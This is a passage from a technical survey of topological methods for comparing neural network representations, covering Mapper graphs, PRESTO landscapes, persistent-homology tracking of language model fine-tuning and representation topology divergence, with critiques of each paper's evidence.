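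A Mapper graph is a version of the Reeb graph for point clouds. The Mapper algorithm divides the range of the function into overlapping intervals and clusters the points whose values fall in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes that share points. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses these graphs to compare neural networks, with the length of the activation vector as the default function. It builds a Mapper graph for each of two models, layers or training stages from the same inputs, and links nodes of the two graphs that have inputs in common. It then draws both graphs together so that matching regions lie in similar positions. One example compares word representations from the last layer of the language model BERT-Base after two and after six epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning.

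This comparison is paired, so it can show that a group of words in one graph has split into several groups in the other. An interleaving distance between unlabelled graphs would not show this. The comparison produces a picture to inspect rather than a single distance with a stability guarantee, and the picture depends on the choice of function, intervals and clustering method. Yan and colleagues use the same settings for both graphs to keep their resolution comparable, but the clustering radius is a fixed distance, so the graphs are comparable only if the two point clouds have similar scales.

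When two models receive the same inputs, we can also construct an interleaving between their filtrations directly by sending each input's point in one model to the same input's point in the other. The required shift is the largest difference between corresponding entries in the two distance tables, which is 2 for models A and B. This interleaving describes a translation between the models, but a single badly placed input can determine the size of the shift. Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coherent Representations*, also construct an explicit interleaving, but between the inputs and the features of one network.

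## Comparing many models by their diagrams alone: PRESTO and training checkpoints

An unpaired comparison needs only one persistence diagram per model, so a researcher can compare hundreds of models. Such comparisons are especially useful for measuring how much a representation depends on settings chosen before training, and for following one model as it trains.

### Early unpaired measures

Generative models were an early case for comparison without pairing, because the images they produce resemble the real training images but have no one-to-one match with them. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, compared real and generated images by their loops. From each set, they picked 64 images at random as landmarks, built a filtration on them, and recorded the share of the filtration with no loops, one loop, two loops and so on. By default they repeated this 10,000 times and averaged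 the shares. The Geometry Score is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets' averages.

The score detected one severe failure. Khrulkov and Oseledets deliberately weakened a face generator until its images showed little variety, and its score stayed high throughout training, while a sound generator's score fell quickly. Smaller differences were harder to detect. *Quality Evaluation of GANs Using Cross Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) tracked the score over 50 epochs on three image datasets and found that it varied widely, with no clear relation to training progress or image quality. Some of that variation may be due to the smaller sample, which was 2,000 images per epoch because the original work's 10,000 took too long. *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets* (2022) also lists the method's heavy computation as a drawback.

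Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, used the flow of heat instead of persistent homology. They link each point to its five nearest neighbours and let heat spread along the links. The heat trace $h(t)=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$ is the amount of heat still at its starting point after time $t$, summed over all points, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. At small $t$ the trace depends on small neighbourhoods, and as $t$ grows it approaches the number of separate pieces. Their Intrinsic Multi-scale Distance, or IMD, is the largest gap between two heat traces, weighted towards medium times:

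$$\mathrm{IMD}(X,Y)=\sup_{t>0}\ e^{-2(t+1/t)}\,\bigl|h_X(t)-h_Y(t)\bigr|$$

IMD is a lower bound on a form of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, a relative of the Gromov-Hausdorff distance that averages over pairs of points instead of taking the worst case. A large IMD therefore shows that two clouds differ, but a small one doesn't show that they are alike. Tsitsulin and colleagues used it to compare word vectors from 16 languages, which share no vocabulary, and to track the layers of a network during training.

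In *Characterizing and Measuring the Similarity of Neural Networks with Persistent Homology*, Pérez-Fernández, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021) built a filtration from a network's weights rather than its activations. Each neuron is a vertex, each weight is a directed edge, and the strongest edges enter first. As a control, they shuffled the order of the input features in five ways and trained five networks on each ordering. The 25 diagrams were close to one another, whereas subtracting the weight matrices directly gave large differences. They concluded that the method captures what a network has learned and abstracts away the specific weights.

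The control is too weak to support this conclusion. Reordering the inputs only relabels vertices, which scrambles a table of weights but never changes a persistence diagram. The 25 networks also had the same architecture, so a similar spread of weight sizes might alone produce similar diagrams. Pérez-Fernández and colleagues tried three ways of turning their diagrams into functions and found that persistence landscapes, which PRESTO uses on activations, were unhelpful for comparing networks.

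### How PRESTO turns a model into a landscape

Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, wanted to measure how much a representation depends on choices such as the architecture, the learning rate, the random start and the dataset. They borrowed the idea of multiverse analysis from psychology, where researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and examine all the results together. Their method, PRESTO, treats each model in five steps:

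1. Feed a set of inputs to the model and record the vectors it produces.
2. Estimate the diameter of the cloud, meaning its largest distance, and divide every vector by it. This step is optional.
3. Project the cloud onto a few dimensions. One can use principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance, or a set of random projections.
4. Compute the persistence diagram of the projected points from an alpha complex, which takes its simplices from a triangulation of the cloud.
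5. Turn the diagram into a persistence landscape. With random projections, average the landscapes.

The projection makes the method fast. An alpha complex has far fewer simplices than a Vietoris-Rips complex in two or three dimensions, but it would be unmanageable in hundreds of dimensions. Wayland and colleagues timed a comparison of two random clouds with 16,384 points in 512 dimensions on a single processor. PRESTO, projecting to two dimensions, took 1.2 seconds without normalization and 11 seconds with it. Building the Vietoris-Rips complexes took 273 seconds, and IMD took 101. They also report 2,445 seconds for CKA, but this probably reflects the implementation, because linear CKA needs only the products $Y^{\mathsf T}X$, $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$, whose size doesn't grow with the number of inputs.

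The last step is there because diagrams are awkward to average. Two diagrams may have different numbers of points, and nothing determines which points to average with which. Functions don't have this problem. To build a landscape, we replace each bar from $b$ to $d$ with a tent that rises from zero at $b$, peaks halfway along and returns to zero at $d$:

$$\Lambda_{b,d}(t)=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(t-b,\ d-t)\bigr)$$

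The landscape is the sequence of functions $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, where $\lambda_k(t)$ is the height of the $k$-th highest tent at $t$. For example, suppose a diagram has the bars $[0,4)$ and $[1,5)$. Their tents both have height 2, with peaks at $t=2$ and $t=3$. At $t=2$ the first tent has height 2 and the second has height 1, so $\lambda_1(2)=2$ and $\lambda_2(2)=1$. Overall, $\lambda_1$ follows the upper outline of the two tents, and $\lambda_2$ follows the outline of their overlap, which is a smaller tent from 1 to 4 with height 1.5.

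PRESTO measures the size of a landscape by its $L^p$ norm, usually with $p=2$. In that case the norm has a simple form:

$$\lVert\lambda\rVert_2^2=\sum_k\int\lambda_k(t)^2\,dt=\sum_i\frac{(d_i-b_i)^3}{12}$$

At each $t$, the landscape only sorts the heights of the tents, which leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Each bar of length $\ell$ therefore contributes $\ell^3/12$ to the squared $L^2$ norm, so the norm depends on how long the bars are and not on where they start. Because of the cube, long bars count much more than short ones.

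### Distance, variance and sensitivity

The PRESTO distance between two models adds up the distances between their landscapes for clusters, loops and voids. Write $L_x(M)$ for the landscape of model $M$ in homology dimension $x$, and $h$ for the highest dimension considered, usually 2:

$$\mathrm{PD}(M,M')=\sum_{x=0}^{h}\bigl\lVert L_x(M)-L_x(M')\bigr\rVert_p$$

If one model has the single bar $[0,4)$ and another has $[1,5)$, their landscapes are $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ apart. Clouds with the same barcode, such as those of models A and B in the running example, have distance 0 if we skip the projection.

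To measure the spread of a whole collection of $N$ models, Wayland and colleagues define the PRESTO variance. It uses only the norm of each landscape, with $\mu_x$ as the average norm in dimension $x$:

$$\mathrm{PV}=\frac1N\sum_{x=0}^{h}\ \sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl(\lVert L_x(M_j)\rVert_p-\mu_x\bigr)^2$$

Landscapes of equal norm count as identical here, whatever their shapes. The bars $[0,4)$ and $[1,5)$ both have norm 2.31, so two models with these bars have a variance of 0, although the distance between their landscapes is 1.73. One loop that lasts 4 units also has the same norm as eight loops that last 2 units each, since $4^3=8\times2^3$, so a model with one large ring and a model with eight small ones could show no variance.

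The norms of two landscapes can't differ by more than the distance between the landscapes, so a large variance in the norms shows that the landscapes differ, but they may also differ when the variance is small. Averaging the squared distance of each landscape from the mean landscape would detect the differences in both examples above. This is possible because landscapes can be averaged.

The sensitivity scores apply this variance to groups of models that differ in one choice only. Take a β-VAE, a kind of image model described below, for which Wayland and colleagues tried four values of one weight, three of another and two versions of the training objective, or 24 combinations. To measure sensitivity to the first weight, we sort the models into six groups of four, so that within each group only that weight varies. The individual sensitivity of a group $Q$ is the square root of its variance.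 The local sensitivity to choice $i$ averages the variances over its $q_i$ groups before taking the root, and the global sensitivity also averages over all $c$ choices:

$$\mathrm{PS}_i=\sqrt{\frac1{q_i}\sum_{Q}\mathrm{PV}(Q)}\qquad\quad \mathrm{PS}=\sqrt{\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathrm{PS}_i^2}$$

### The price of the projection

Projecting a point cloud can change its topology. A ring projected edge-on becomes a line segment and loses its loop, and two separate clusters can overlap. PCA avoids the largest changes if a few directions carry most of the variance, but it still removes a ring that lies in low-variance directions.

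Wayland and colleagues define the topological loss $\ell$ as the largest distance between any model's original diagram or landscape and its projected one. If $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the original clouds of two models and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their projections, then

$$d(P_i,P_j)\le d(P_i,E_i)+d(E_i,E_j)+d(E_j,P_j)\le d(E_i,E_j)+2\ell$$

The same argument with the roles exchanged gives a lower bound, so the projection changes the distance between two models by at most $2\ell$. It changes each landscape norm by at most $\ell$, so it also changes a sensitivity score by at most $\ell$.

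Finding $\ell$ requires computing the diagrams of the original high-dimensional clouds, which the projection was meant to avoid. If $\ell$ is larger than the typical distance between models, the projection could create or erase every difference in the results without violating the bound.

For certain projections, Wayland and colleagues give bounds that can be computed in advance. A suitable random projection of $n$ points keeps the bottleneck distance between the normalized original and its projection below $\varepsilon$ if it has more than $8\ln(n)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. For 16,384 points and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 7,800 dimensions, more than any model they studied has. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ it is about 310, but this guarantee is uninformative because any two clouds of diameter 1 are within 0.5 of each other. No finite bar in such a cloud is longer than 1, and an unmatched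 bar counts as half its length. The experiments on language models used one to four dimensions.

PCA has a bound that depends on the variance in the discarded directions. It takes little computation, but it is small only when those directions carry very little of the variance.

These bounds also concern the bottleneck distance, whereas PRESTO uses the $L^2$ distance between landscapes. Wayland and colleagues connect the two with a lemma that the $L^2$ norm of a landscape never exceeds its greatest height, but the lemma fails for diagrams with many bars. A hundred bars of length 0.5, for instance, give a norm of about 1.02 and a greatest height of 0.25. The inequality with $2\ell$ still holds because it needs only the triangle inequality, but the advance bounds apply to the landscape distance only with an additional factor that grows with the number of bars.

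One could estimate the loss directly by computing full diagrams for a small sample of points from a few models. Without this check, it is safer to read a PRESTO distance as a comparison of low-dimensional views of two models.

### What PRESTO found in image and language models

Most of the experiments used variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses each image into a short vector and then tries to reconstruct the image from it. A variational autoencoder also pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution, so that new vectors drawn from that distribution yield plausible images. Wayland and colleagues trained three families, β-VAE, InfoVAE and WAE, on five image datasets. With 24 combinations of settings per family and two training set sizes, this made 720 models. They also ran six ready-made text models (two large language models and four smaller sentence models) on 16,384 texts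 from each of four collections: scientific abstracts, patents and two sets of news summaries.

The PRESTO paper first compares PRESTO with CKA and with representation topology divergence (RTD), a topological measure that uses the pairing of inputs. It finds no consistent correlation across random data, autoencoders and language models, and presents this as desirable because CKA has known weaknesses. But the lack of correlation could mean either that PRESTO detects something the other measures miss or that it is noisy. In a small test on the layers of image classifiers, PRESTO and CKA did agree on which layers were alike, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (negative because PRESTO measures distance and CKA measures similarity). The expected answer was known in that test, since neighbouring layers should resemble each other more than distant ones.

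PRESTO's landscape norms were only loosely related to performance. Among β-VAEs, models with larger norms tended to have larger reconstruction errors, but models with similar errors had widely varying norms. Performance therefore doesn't determine the shape of the representation, at least as the norms measure it.

InfoVAE stood out as the least stable family:

| Family | Average sensitivity | Spread of sensitivity | Spread of norms relative to their mean |
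|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.0066 | 0.0014 | 9% |
| InfoVAE | 0.0078 | 0.0046 | 27% |
| WAE | 0.0075 | 0.0009 | 6% |

The average sensitivities are similar. InfoVAE differs mainly in that changing one setting has little effect in some parts of the search space and a large effect in others. It also performed worst of the three overall, so some of its unusual landscapes may come from runs that failed to learn the task.

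In another experiment, Wayland and colleagues isolated the effect of the random seed by training eight β-VAEs on handwritten digits with otherwise identical settings. The sensitivity fell from 0.0188 before training to 0.0076 after, although one seed still gave an unusual result. This suggests that training makes the shapes more alike. It doesn't show that the models arrange the same digits in the same places, because the score compares only norms and doesn't match points between models.

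The text results are harder to interpret. PRESTO separated the two large language models from the four smaller ones, but the large models also produce vectors with more dimensions (1,024 and 1,536, versus 384 or 768). A test on models with equal dimensions would be needed to separate the effect of dimension from that of size or training. The sensitivity scores also depend on the method's settings. They fell as the number of texts increased and rose with the number of projected dimensions, so a sensitivity of 0.007 means little except in comparison with another score computed the same way.

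Wayland and colleagues also used the distances to shorten the search for good settings. They chose a threshold distance, then picked representative combinations of settings so that every combination was within that distance of a representative. In the autoencoder experiments, half of the combinations were enough to represent the rest with little topological distortion.

Computing the distances requires trained models, so the method saves computation only if distances from a less demanding setting, such as another dataset or a smaller training set, carry over to the more demanding one. Distances carried over between datasets for β-VAE but not for the other two families. Also, if models with similar landscapes can perform differently, a representative's performance is a poor guide to the performance of the settings it represents. The method is better suited to finding a varied set of representations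 than to finding the best model.

### Does variation prevent interpretation?

Wayland and colleagues argue that if models with similar performance have very dissimilar latent spaces, we can't use those spaces to understand the models, and other things being equal we should prefer models whose representations vary less.

This is partly right. Suppose a researcher finds that one autoencoder arranges faces along a ring according to the direction they look in. If other models do the task equally well without such a ring, the task doesn't require it, and the researcher can't assume that the next model will have one. Such variation is a good reason to examine several models before making a general claim.

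But an explanation of one model doesn't become false because another model works differently, just as we can understand two programs that sort a list by different methods. If the first autoencoder's decoder uses the position on the ring to draw the face, that remains true however other autoencoders work.

Two models can also be a large PRESTO distance apart and still encode the same information. If the second model stores the same ring stretched in one direction, the landscapes differ, but the decoder's first layer can undo the stretch. This is likely to matter for autoencoders in particular, because Wayland and colleagues varied the weight on the term that pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution. Changing that weight can alter the spread of the cloud without changing what the model has learned about the images.

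Low variation is no guarantee either, since different clouds can share a diagram and different landscapes can share a norm.

One could test the claim by explaining how several models encode known factors, such as shape and position, in images generated from those factors. If an explanation of one model stopped applying to others as the PRESTO distance between them grew, the distance would predict a failure of interpretation. One of the five datasets, dsprites, consists of such images, but Wayland and colleagues don't report this test. Without it, their results support caution about generalizing from one model, but not the claim that its representation can't be understood.

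### Following language models through fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, compared each model with earlier versions of itself. They fine-tuned four language models on responses that human raters had preferred, using a dataset that Anthropic released for training assistants. TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B were base models, trained only to predict text, while Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) had already learned to follow instructions. They trained each model in three separate runs, on helpful responses, harmless responses and a mixture of the two. All runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices.

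At each checkpoint, or saved state of the model, they ran 250 prompts in each of three conditions and recorded the activations at each prompt's last token in five evenly spaced layers. This gave a cloud of 250 points for each condition and layer. They drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points from each cloud and computed Vietoris-Rips diagrams for clusters and loops. They saved a checkpoint every 5 steps up to step 50 to see the start of training in detail.

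They used the diagrams in two ways. The topological velocity $v_t$ is the order-2 Wasserstein distance between the loop diagrams $D_{t-1}$ and $D_t$ of successive checkpoints:

$$v_t=W_2(D_{t-1},D_t)$$

They also reduced each barcode to 41 numbers: 19 for clusters, 21 for loops and the ratio of the two bar counts. The 41 include averages and spreads of the births, deaths and lengths, and the persistence entropy. If $\ell_i$ is the length of bar $i$ and $p_i=\ell_i/\sum_j\ell_j$ is its share of the total, the entropy is

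$$-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

It is highest when all bars have the same length and falls when a few long bars dominate.

In every model, the velocity rose, peaked and fell within the first few dozen steps. The peak came at step 15 or 20 in Gemma and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. Malhotra and colleagues measured what share of the total movement fell in the first third of training, then recomputed it after shuffling the checkpoints. The share was significantly larger in the true order than in shuffled order for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training objective. Repeating the early runs with three seeds per base model gave nearly the same curves.

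The burst is therefore well established, but there is less reason to call it topological, because the centre of the cloud, its total variance and its average pairwise distance all changed in a burst at the same time. The shuffling test shows only that change was concentrated early, as it would be in any training process that makes its largest adjustments first. Malhotra and colleagues also observe that larger models peak earlier, but the four models come from four families, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of their other differences.

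Malhotra and colleagues claim in their abstract that the helpful, harmless and mixed runs follow distinguishable topological trajectories, but during the early burst they did not. For each base model, they took nine runs, three seeds for each objective, and tested whether grouping the runs by objective separated them better than other groupings did. The $p$-values were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, which show no sign of separation. Values this close to 1 may arise because runs with different objectives shared a seed. If the seed matters more than the objective, a random grouping will often separate the runs better than the true one.

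The claim thus rests on the end of training, where each objective had only one run. The same test is useless there, because exchanging the labels of single runs leaves the measure of separation unchanged. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on effect sizes. In Gemma, a few features of the loops differed between objectives by one to two standard deviations. They also report that the energy distance between objectives, which measures the gap between two sets of summaries, was positive in every model. But this distance can't be negative, and it is usually positive for any two finite samples. Without repeated full-length runs, we don't know how far apart two runs with the same objective would end up.

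Within each model, the three runs moved the 41 numbers in much the same direction, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.94. Harmless training generally moved them furthest.

Fine-tuning lowered the persistence entropy of the clusters in the three base models and raised it in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues attribute the difference to Phi-3's earlier instruction training, though Phi-3 is the only instruction-trained model in the study. The entropy also has little room to vary. A subsample of 160 points has 159 finite cluster bars, so its entropy can't exceed $\ln 159$, or about 5.07. A cloud of random Gaussian points of the same size and dimension reached about 5.07, because random points in many dimensions are nearly equally far apart. The fine-tuned models also came close to that value. Since a cloud without any structure would also have high entropy, Malhotra and colleagues put more weight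 on how all 41 numbers change together.

The base models refused only 2 to 3% of harmful prompts throughout, even as their diagrams changed, while Phi-3's refusal rate rose to between 8 and 40%, depending on the objective. Because refusals are a coarse measure, Malhotra and colleagues also tracked how much next-token probabilities changed between checkpoints. The topological velocity peaked one checkpoint before these changes did in five of nine comparisons, and at the same checkpoint in the other four. One checkpoint is 5 steps, the smallest lead the study could detect, so the evidence that representations change before outputs is slight.

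The study's best evidence for the usefulness of persistent homology comes from after the burst. In Gemma, the movement of the centre and the change in variance had settled at their lowest levels by about step 35, while the loop velocity stayed elevated. Malhotra and colleagues infer that the representation was still reorganizing in ways that the simpler statistics do not detect.

Noise could produce the same pattern. The matched Gaussian cloud had about 238 loops, none of them meaningful, so many of the loops in a real cloud of this size may also be accidental. The Wasserstein distance adds up the changes in every loop. If each prompt's vector keeps shifting slightly, hundreds of short bars will change a little at every checkpoint, while the centre and the variance will barely move because the shifts average out.

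A paired control could help decide between these readings. Each checkpoint received the same 250 prompts, so one can compare the distance tables of successive checkpoints entry by entry, as in representational similarity analysis. The study's three geometric statistics don't make this comparison, because each reduces the cloud to its centre or to a single average. If the distances between individual prompts kept changing for as long as the loops did, ordinary movement of the points would explain the longer signal without reference to loops.

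## Representation topology divergence: comparing two models on the same inputs

Representation topology divergence (RTD) compares two models on the same inputs. It measures the range of distance scales over which inputs are connected in one model's representation but still separate in the other's. Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Representation Topology Divergence* as an alternative to CKA that responds to clusters and loops and accounts for which inputs form them.

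### Building the cross-barcode

The method starts from a distance table for each model and divides each table by its own 90th percentile, which puts the two on a similar scale. It then makes a third table by taking the smaller of the two entries for every pair of inputs:

$$m_{ij}=\min(w_{ij},\,w'_{ij})$$

At scale $t$, this minimum table links two inputs if at least one model places them within $t$ of each other. It therefore has all of model A's links, plus any that only model B has. B's extra links can merge two clusters that are still separate in A, or close a loop that A does not have. Each difference begins at the scale where it appears in the minimum table and ends at the scale where A's own links produce the same merge or loop.

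For models A and B of the running example, with the distances left as they are, the minimum table is as follows.

| Minimum | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| d | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the minimum table, a, b and c are connected at scale 1, because A links a to b and B links b to c. In A alone, c does not join a and b until scale 3, so comparing A with the minimum table gives one bar from 1 to 3. Comparing B with the minimum table also gives one bar from 1 to 3, because a does not join b and c until scale 3 in B. No loops arise, so RTD is 2 in each direction, although A and B have identical persistence diagrams.

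To find all these differences in one calculation, Barannikov and colleagues build an auxiliary graph with two vertices, $i$ and $i'$, for each input, and one extra vertex $O$.

| Link | Scale at which it enters |
|---|---|
| $O$ to $i$ | 0 |
| $i$ to $i'$ | 0 |
| $i$ to $j$ | $w_{ij}$ |
| $i'$ to $j'$ | $m_{ij}$ |
| $i$ to $j'$, if $i$ comes before $j$ | $w_{ij}$ |
| any other | never |

At scale 0 the links run from $O$ to each $i$ and on to $i'$, so the graph is connected and has no loops. In the example, the link from b′ to c′ enters at scale 1 and closes the loop O–b–b′–c′–c–O. The links from b to c and from b to c′ enter at scale 3, along with three triangles that fill the loop. A merger that has not yet happened in A thus becomes a loop in the auxiliary graph, here with a bar from 1 to 3.

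An exact sequence shows that the H1 barcode of this graph misses neither kind of difference:

$$H_1(A)\to H_1(\min)\to H_1(\text{auxiliary})\to H_0(A)\to H_0(\min)\to 0$$

A sequence is exact when the output of each map is exactly the set of elements that the next map sends to zero. Therefore, at every scale, the number of loops in the auxiliary graph equals the number of loops in the minimum table that do not come from A, plus the number of mergers that have occurred in the minimum table but not yet in A. The H1 barcode of the auxiliary graph is the cross-barcode, and RTD(A, B) is the total length of its bars.

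The usual score is the average of RTD(A, B) and RTD(B, A). By default, Barannikov and colleagues compute it on 500 randomly chosen inputs, repeat this ten times and take the mean. Subsampling keeps the computation manageable, since even 500 inputs produce an auxiliary graph with 1,001 vertices. Wang and Hu report that RTD took several days for 1,000 inputs in their comparison of network layers, so they used 500.

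### What a score of zero implies

Barannikov and colleagues prove that if the cross-barcodes are empty in both directions and in every dimension from 1 up, the two models have the same ordinary barcodes and their features lie in the same places. This is much stronger than a bottleneck distance of zero, which models A and B have even though their groupings differ.

The usual score covers only dimension 1. A zero there guarantees that both models have the same clusters at every scale, with the same inputs in each, but not that they have the same loops. Suppose four inputs form a square with sides of length 1 in one model and a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 1 in the other. The square has a loop from scale 1 to √2, while the tetrahedron has none. In the minimum table all six distances are 1, so all four inputs merge at scale 1, as they do in both models, and no loop forms. RTD is therefore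 zero in both directions. Normalization does not change this if both models also have a fifth input at the same large distance from the other four, since this distance then sets the 90th percentile in both tables. The cross-barcode in dimension 2 would record the square's loop, because it covers loops in one model that are already filled in the minimum table.

The divergence can also be zero when the distances differ. For example, three inputs in a chain with links of length 1 and 2 merge at the same scales whether the chain is straight or slightly bent, but bending it changes the distance between its ends.

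Barannikov and colleagues compute homology modulo 2, which leaves a subtler gap. Suppose a loop bounds no surface when traversed once but does when traversed three times. Since three equals one modulo 2, the calculation treats the loop as filled. Walch (2025), in *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks*, studies such features, called torsion, and finds them fragile. Shifting 10 of 600 points removed all torsion from a synthetic cloud. Features this fragile are unlikely to matter much when comparing trained networks, and the dimensions left out of the usual score are a more practical concern.

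Scores above zero are hard to interpret on their own because they have no upper limit and grow with the number of inputs. RTD is also not strictly a distance, because it can violate the triangle inequality. When Barannikov and colleagues compared word vectors from 90 recurrent language networks, the inequality held for 97% of triples.

### Synthetic clusters and rings

In 2022, Barannikov and colleagues first tested RTD on point clouds with a known structure. In the cluster test, they drew 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution, split them into between 2 and 12 clusters placed on a circle of radius 10, and compared each result with the original cloud. In the ring test, they compared 500 points on five concentric rings with the same points arranged on five, four, three, two and one rings. A good score should grow with the number of clusters or the difference in the number of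 rings. They measured how well the scores followed this order with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is perfect and −1 when it is reversed.

| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |

IMD is the unpaired heat-based distance of Tsitsulin and colleagues, and SVCCA is a variant of canonical correlation analysis that first discards low-variance directions. Other versions of CKA did no better on the clusters. The ring test had only five clouds, so a correlation of 0.8 means that one of the ten pairs was in the wrong order. RTD was slow even at this size, taking 19.7 seconds on the cluster test, while CKA took 0.07 seconds.

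CKA was also erratic on two-dimensional maps of handwritten digits made with UMAP, a data visualization method. UMAP's number-of-neighbours setting controls how clearly the clusters separate. CKA gave the maps made with 10 and 200 neighbours a higher similarity score than those made with 10 and 20, whereas RTD grew steadily with the difference in the number of neighbours.

These tests show that CKA can miss a visually obvious change in clustering, but they don't establish that RTD succeeds because it detects clusters. A later result on the same point clouds, described below, suggests that RTD succeeds for another reason.

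### Agreement with the models' predictions

Barannikov and colleagues then compared RTD with differences in networks' predictions. They trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, on the CIFAR datasets of small photographs, and compared the representation after each epoch with the final one. They also measured disagreement, the share of images that the network labeled differently at the two points in training, divided by the average error rate. Across training, RTD had a correlation with disagreement of 0.976 for VGG-11 and 0.971 for ResNet-20. CKA, subtracted from 1 to make it a dissimilarity, had correlations of 0.818 and 0.924.

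They also altered the test images by increasing amounts and tracked how far ResNet-20's representations moved. This time they correlated both measures with the error rate as well.

| Alteration | Disagreement: RTD | Disagreement: 1 − CKA | Error rate: RTD | Error rate: 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.966 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Blur | 0.982 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.999 |
| Grayscale | 0.990 | 0.928 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
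| Hue | 0.978 | 0.927 | 0.935 | 0.944 |
| Zoom | 0.950 | 0.886 | 0.946 | 0.994 |
| Brightness | 0.975 | 0.854 | 0.921 | 0.997 |
| Contrast | 0.936 | 0.851 | 0.937 | 0.998 |
| Rotation | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.940 | 0.981 |

RTD follows disagreement more closely in all eight cases, but CKA follows the error rate more closely in seven of them. The same reversal occurred with a network trained on 100 classes of photographs and then fine-tuned to recognize ten others. The paper's main text emphasizes disagreement and reports the error rates only in an appendix. Neither target is obviously the right one, so the experiments don't show that RTD is the better guide to behaviour in general.

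The correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. As training proceeds or an image gets blurrier, every measure of change moves in one direction, and two steadily rising curves correlate highly. The difference between 0.97 and 0.92 reflects the shapes of the curves.

A comparison of ensembles avoids this problem because it doesn't follow a trend. Four ResNet-20 networks trained from separate random starts should differ more from one another than four taken from a single long training run. Disagreement was 34% lower in the second group, RTD was 32% lower, and 1 − CKA was 65% lower. The drop in RTD closely matches the drop in disagreement, but this is a single comparison.

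All these comparisons with predictions tested RTD only against CKA. Since RTD is computed from distances, correlating the two distance tables directly, as in representational similarity analysis, would have been a useful control. Without it, we can't tell how much of RTD's agreement with predictions comes from topology and how much from simply using distances.

### RTD-lite and spanning trees

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, made the method much faster by dropping the loops. Their score keeps only the mergers that one model has yet to make, and it reduces to a difference between the total lengths of two minimum spanning trees:

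$$\text{RTD-lite}(A,B)=\mathrm{MST}(w)-\mathrm{MST}(m)$$

The number of tree links longer than $t$ is one less than the number of clusters at scale $t$. Integrating this number over all scales gives the total length of the tree. The shortfall in A's mergers relative to the minimum table at scale $t$ is the difference between their numbers of clusters, so its integral over all scales is the difference between their tree lengths.

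In the running example, the trees of A and B both have length 6 and the tree of the minimum table has length 4, so RTD-lite is 2 in each direction. The example has no loops, so the full RTD has the same value. In general, RTD equals RTD-lite plus the contribution of loops, provided both use the same inputs and normalization.

The computation RTD-lite requires grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. On 50,000 images it took 3.75 minutes, while the full RTD ran out of memory. CKA took 36 minutes, though this again reflects a slow implementation. Tulchinskii and colleagues also repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues with ten copies of another image classifier. RTD and RTD-lite both found the corresponding layer 98% of the time, and CKA 96%. Dropping the loops did not reduce accuracy here, though all three methods scored so close to 100% that the test could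 barely distinguish them.

Tulchinskii and colleagues also used RTD-lite to compare corresponding layers of the language model LLaMA2-7B and its chat-tuned version. Each cloud consisted of the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single text or dialogue. Scores for texts and dialogues were close in the lower half of the network and moved apart in the upper layers. They take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning significantly changes only the later layers' weights. But a gap between the scores for two kinds of text doesn't measure changes in weights. The texts were also longer than the dialogues, averaging 320 tokens against 181, and RTD-lite adds up one bar for each spanning-tree link, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

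### The cluster test in reverse

On the cluster test, RTD-lite fell steadily as the number of clusters rose. Tulchinskii and colleagues reported a rank correlation of −1.0, compared with 1.0 for RTD, and suggested that clusters spread around a circle start to resemble a single cluster again as their number grows. Wang and Hu found the same inverted trend in 2026 and concluded that a robust measure also needs the larger distance in each pair.

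RTD is the sum of RTD-lite, which compares clusters, and a contribution from loops. RTD-lite falls as clusters are added, when it should rise, so the increase in RTD that gives it a perfect score must come entirely from loops. The 2022 paper nevertheless presents the test as evidence that RTD detects cluster structure.

Normalization may also explain the fall. The 90th percentile of the distances is about 3 in a normal cloud with unit variance, but about 20 once the parts lie on a circle of radius 10. Dividing by this percentile makes the distances within each cluster much smaller than the distances between the same inputs in the original cloud. Most links in the minimum table's tree therefore come from these smaller distances, and RTD-lite largely measures how much they shrank.

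If the points are assigned to clusters at random, each cluster gets sparser as the number of clusters $k$ grows, and the total length of the links within clusters grows roughly as $\sqrt k$. The tree of the minimum table gets longer while the tree of the original cloud stays the same length, so the difference between their lengths falls. Wang and Hu's figures for the full RTD are consistent with this explanation. The score in one direction exceeded the score in the other by 13.1 with two clusters and by 7.7 with twelve. Repeating the test with constant spacing within clusters would show whether the trend persists.

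### The symmetric version

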